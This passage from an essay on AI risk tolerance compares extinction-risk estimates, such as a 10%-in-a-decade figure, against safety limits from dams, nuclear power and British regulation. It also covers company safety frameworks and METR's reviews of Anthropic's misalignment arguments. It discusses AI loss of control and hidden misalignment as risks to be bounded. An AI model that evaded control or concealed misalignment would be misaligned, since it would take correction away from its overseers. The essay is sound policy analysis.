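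Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies set risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. They didn't want companies to decide by these thresholds alone, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. A company would use its risk threshold to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, then test its models for those capabilities. For example, it might ask how good a model's instructions for making a biological weapon would have to be before the risk passed the threshold.

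Limits vary widely between industries, so anyone copying one for AI still has to choose which. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million a year for moving dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations in Switzerland. The total risk allowed also depends on what each limit covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. Ten AI companies that were each allowed a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would together be allowed 1 in 100,000.

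Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer to express risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. A fixed limit on that product plots as a criterion line with a slope of 1. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a maximum probability for a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set one.

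*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, though a company with a low score may do more than it has written down. No policy expressed risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity.

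Some policies included death tolls. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse, such as terrorism, and set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory, so it set no acceptance criteria for them. None of these three companies therefore had a limit for loss of control, the risk most likely to produce a step at H.

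Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of a stated risk tolerance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). These thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often omit outside factors that affect how likely it is. Many companies also judge marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline such as a rival's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a company allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, 24 successive releases can all meet that limit while raising the risk to about ten times its starting level.

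The laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law.

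On an F-N plot, a threshold like this is a vertical line near the left edge. It puts a disaster with 51 deaths in the same legal class as extinction, which would kill about 157 million times as many people. A low threshold is sensible for laws about publishing policies and reporting incidents, because it catches problems early. But "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify a probability, so it doesn't set a height on the plot. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, as Stelling and colleagues note, but it can't fine a developer for exceeding a tolerance the developer never stated.

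### Ten per cent in a decade

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

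Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, takes Hubinger's figure less seriously and is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. But the figure isn't unusual among prominent people in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10–20%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him at another time as saying he thought 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments.

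Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance, spread evenly over ten years, is a little over 1% a year. The slope-1 line through Britain's HSE anchor point allows 1.25 in a trillion a year at H, so his estimate is about 8 billion times the limit. It is roughly the frequency that the same line allows for accidents that kill one or more people, which is 1% a year.

The next table compares several estimates with three limits. The HSE line and the flat American dam line, at 1 in a million, have to be extended to H. The third limit needs no extension because it applies to each person separately. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public. If everyone dies with probability p, then p is also each person's risk.

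| Estimate of extinction from AI | Per year | Multiple of HSE line, slope 1 | Multiple of flat dam line | Multiple of individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 | 8.4 billion | 10,500 | 105 |
| AI experts in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 310 million | 390 | 4 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 39 million | 49 | 0.5 |
| The 2023 sceptics, 0.1% by 2100 | 1 in 77,000 | 10 million | 13 | 0.13 |
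| One in a million a year, for comparison | 1 in a million | 800,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

Every estimate in the debate exceeds the HSE line, including the sceptics'. So would a chance of one in a million, which hardly anyone involved would find alarming by comparison. The estimates exceed the limit by different multiples, but these add nothing to a comparison of the probabilities themselves, because dividing 1% and one in a million by the same limit still leaves the first 10,000 times the second.

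The individual limit is the only one of the three that gives different results for the two groups of forecasters. The AI experts' median estimate is above the limit. The superforecasters' median is below it but still above 1 in a million, so the duty to reduce the risk further applies. But even a chance of extinction exactly at the limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year.

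### How low can the evidence go?

Passing the HSE line would take a very small probability and good reasons to believe it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an idea of the reasons available now. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "low". For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up everywhere. Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way these models were trained, and direct tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that two of the four make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

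If "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the four are independent chances of missing the problem, their product is 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. Assuming independence is generous because the four share methods and people. Anthropic also thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. Taking that as 60% lowers the figure to about 1 in 2,800, which is still about 290 million times the HSE limit.

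The comparison is a bit unfair, since a misaligned model might never attempt a catastrophe, and most catastrophes wouldn't kill everyone. But the further reduction would have to come from evidence about what the models can do.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

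Those doubts limit what we can conclude from the word "low". If a method would give the same answer whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, its answer isn't evidence for the smaller number. Ord and colleagues give a formula for estimating risk when an argument might be flawed. Under that formula, if there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the possible flaw adds 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. To stay within the HSE limit with the same 10%, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be no more than about 1 in 80 billion.

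The review is limited too, because it was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, though the company redacted nothing.

Reassurance based on weak capabilities also lasts only until models become more capable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in August. Hubinger's 10% covers the systems that companies might build over the next ten years, so it doesn't contradict either rating. For the same reason, a favourable report on this summer's models can't establish how dangerous those future systems would be.

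Capability thresholds can be contentious too, although they were supposed to be easier to judge than risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

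Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss of control as being at an early stage. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to seize control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead. Nobody currently knows how to show that the risk is below a yearly limit with eleven zeros after the decimal point.

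### Keep the line or set a cap

One response is to keep the line and accept that everything fails. This verdict is at least robust, because Hubinger's estimate misses the line by a factor of 8 billion. It would still fail if he were wrong by a factor of a million and the line's starting point were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Keeping the line also allows AI to be compared with other things people build. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post that collects safety limits from many fields, includes an American structural standard that aims to keep the chance of sudden, widespread failure of a hospital building to 1 in 10 million a year. It also cites the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse was far too high for one building. The post argues that many people have become too comfortable with chances of extinction that would be illegal as risks to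 individuals.

A regulator who checks only whether a risk is above the line would treat a company the same after it cut its annual chance of causing extinction from 1% to one in a million, because both are above the line. Yet expected deaths would have fallen from 80 million a year to 8,000. Dam regulators partly avoid this problem by considering how far each dam is above the line when they decide which to repair first. AI regulators could set priorities by the probability of extinction itself, without a line.

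Another option is to end the line where experience with accidents ends, perhaps at a few thousand deaths, and cap the probability of extinction separately. Campos and colleagues' scenario form would suit the separate cap, since it requires only a description of the outcome and a number. As with the asteroid test for colliders, nobody would have to choose a slope.

No cap is clearly both strict enough to defend and loose enough to be useful. A cap of 1 in 10,000 a year would separate the AI experts' estimates from the superforecasters', but few voters would knowingly accept 800,000 expected deaths a year. A cap of 1 in a billion a year, the looser asteroid limit, lowers expected deaths to 8 a year, but every estimate in the table fails again. A strict cap also rewards companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside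 assessors, which helps only if the assessors have a method that works. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* objects to the whole exercise because of this incentive, and warns against rules that ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

### As low as practicable, or none

The same post instead favors requiring developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the rule that dam owners follow below their line. Even when nobody agrees on the probability, a reviewer can ask whether a known safeguard is missing or whether a developer could have waited for better tests, and insist on the safeguard or the wait.

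Applying ALARP means judging when a safeguard costs too much, and that judgment still depends on the probability of extinction, which the rule seemed to avoid. At $9.2 million per life, the figure that American dam regulators cite, removing a 1% yearly chance of extinction is worth about $740 trillion a year. That is several times world economic output, so almost no safeguard would cost too much, including a complete halt. If the yearly chance is instead at the HSE limit of 1.25 in a trillion, removing it is worth about $92,000 a year, less than the salary of one safety engineer.

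The larger objection is that "practicable" depends on what people know how to do. If nobody knows how to get the risk below 1%, a developer can do everything practicable and still carry a 1% risk. Most industries prevent this by combining ALARP with an upper limit on risk. AI companies could also argue that waiting isn't practicable while their rivals keep going. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them weigh their safeguards against competitors' practices, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic's next policy, from February 2026, dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The critic Nathan Calvin lists this among his complaints in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility.

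Some people would permit no deliberate risk of extinction, because nobody has the consent of 8 billion people to gamble with their lives, there is no second attempt, and a society that waits can still build the technology later. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in extinction. In their view, building it would exceed any sensible risk limit, so there is no need to calibrate one. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

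A literal limit of zero can't work, because no one can prove that a particle collider has exactly no chance of destroying the Earth, and the same problem applies to much biological research. A workable version has to ban a specific activity, such as building superintelligence. Someone must then define that activity and enforce the ban in every country that could break it.

Waiting may also carry a risk of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war is about 1 in 105,000 a year. If an advanced AI could halve that for a century, it would remove a roughly 1 in 2,100 chance of extinction. This would be a reason to accept a small one-off risk from AI if nothing safer could achieve the same reduction, but it wouldn't come close to justifying a 10% risk.

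### What extra consumption is worth

The remaining approach is to treat extinction as a cost and compare it with what AI might provide. The economist Charles Jones does this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, using AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it before stopping for good. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption. Society therefore maximises

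$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption at the start and u is the wellbeing that a person gets from a given level of consumption. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Since 6 is less than 10, starting is worthwhile. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

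How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. With γ = 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed limit.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
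| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With γ = 1, Jones's society accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, but with γ = 2 it stops using AI before consumption has doubled. Economists use both values, and today's economy gives no way to tell which would describe people 55 times as rich.

The ceiling on wellbeing limits the acceptable risk even if AI could provide unlimited wealth. With γ = 2 and today's value of life, present wellbeing is six-sevenths of the maximum, so a single gamble for infinite consumption would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the limit is 1 in 13. With γ = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and any chance of extinction below 100% would be acceptable.

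Jones finds that longer lives affect how much risk is acceptable more than greater wealth does. If AI also led to medicine that sharply cut death rates, even a society with γ = 2 or 3 could accept a much larger risk, because it would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another, rather than to gain consumption it hardly needs.

The best argument for cost-benefit analysis is that it requires someone to write down the benefits expected from taking the risk. A criterion line takes no account of whether AI would cure diseases or only sell advertising, and Kent's critics likewise complained that his collider limits ignored benefits. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to cases with such high stakes and uncertainty. It is hard to apply to harms and public benefits that nobody can price. The people who would benefit may also not be the ones who agreed to the risk.

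In Jones's example, the decision depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should never start. If it is 0.5%, the right side is 20. With γ = 1, society should then run AI for 140 years and accept a total chance of extinction of about 50%. This total is higher than at a yearly risk of 1% because the lower yearly risk makes it worth continuing for much longer. Society should start only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year, and Hubinger's "over 10%" in a decade could be on either side of that threshold.
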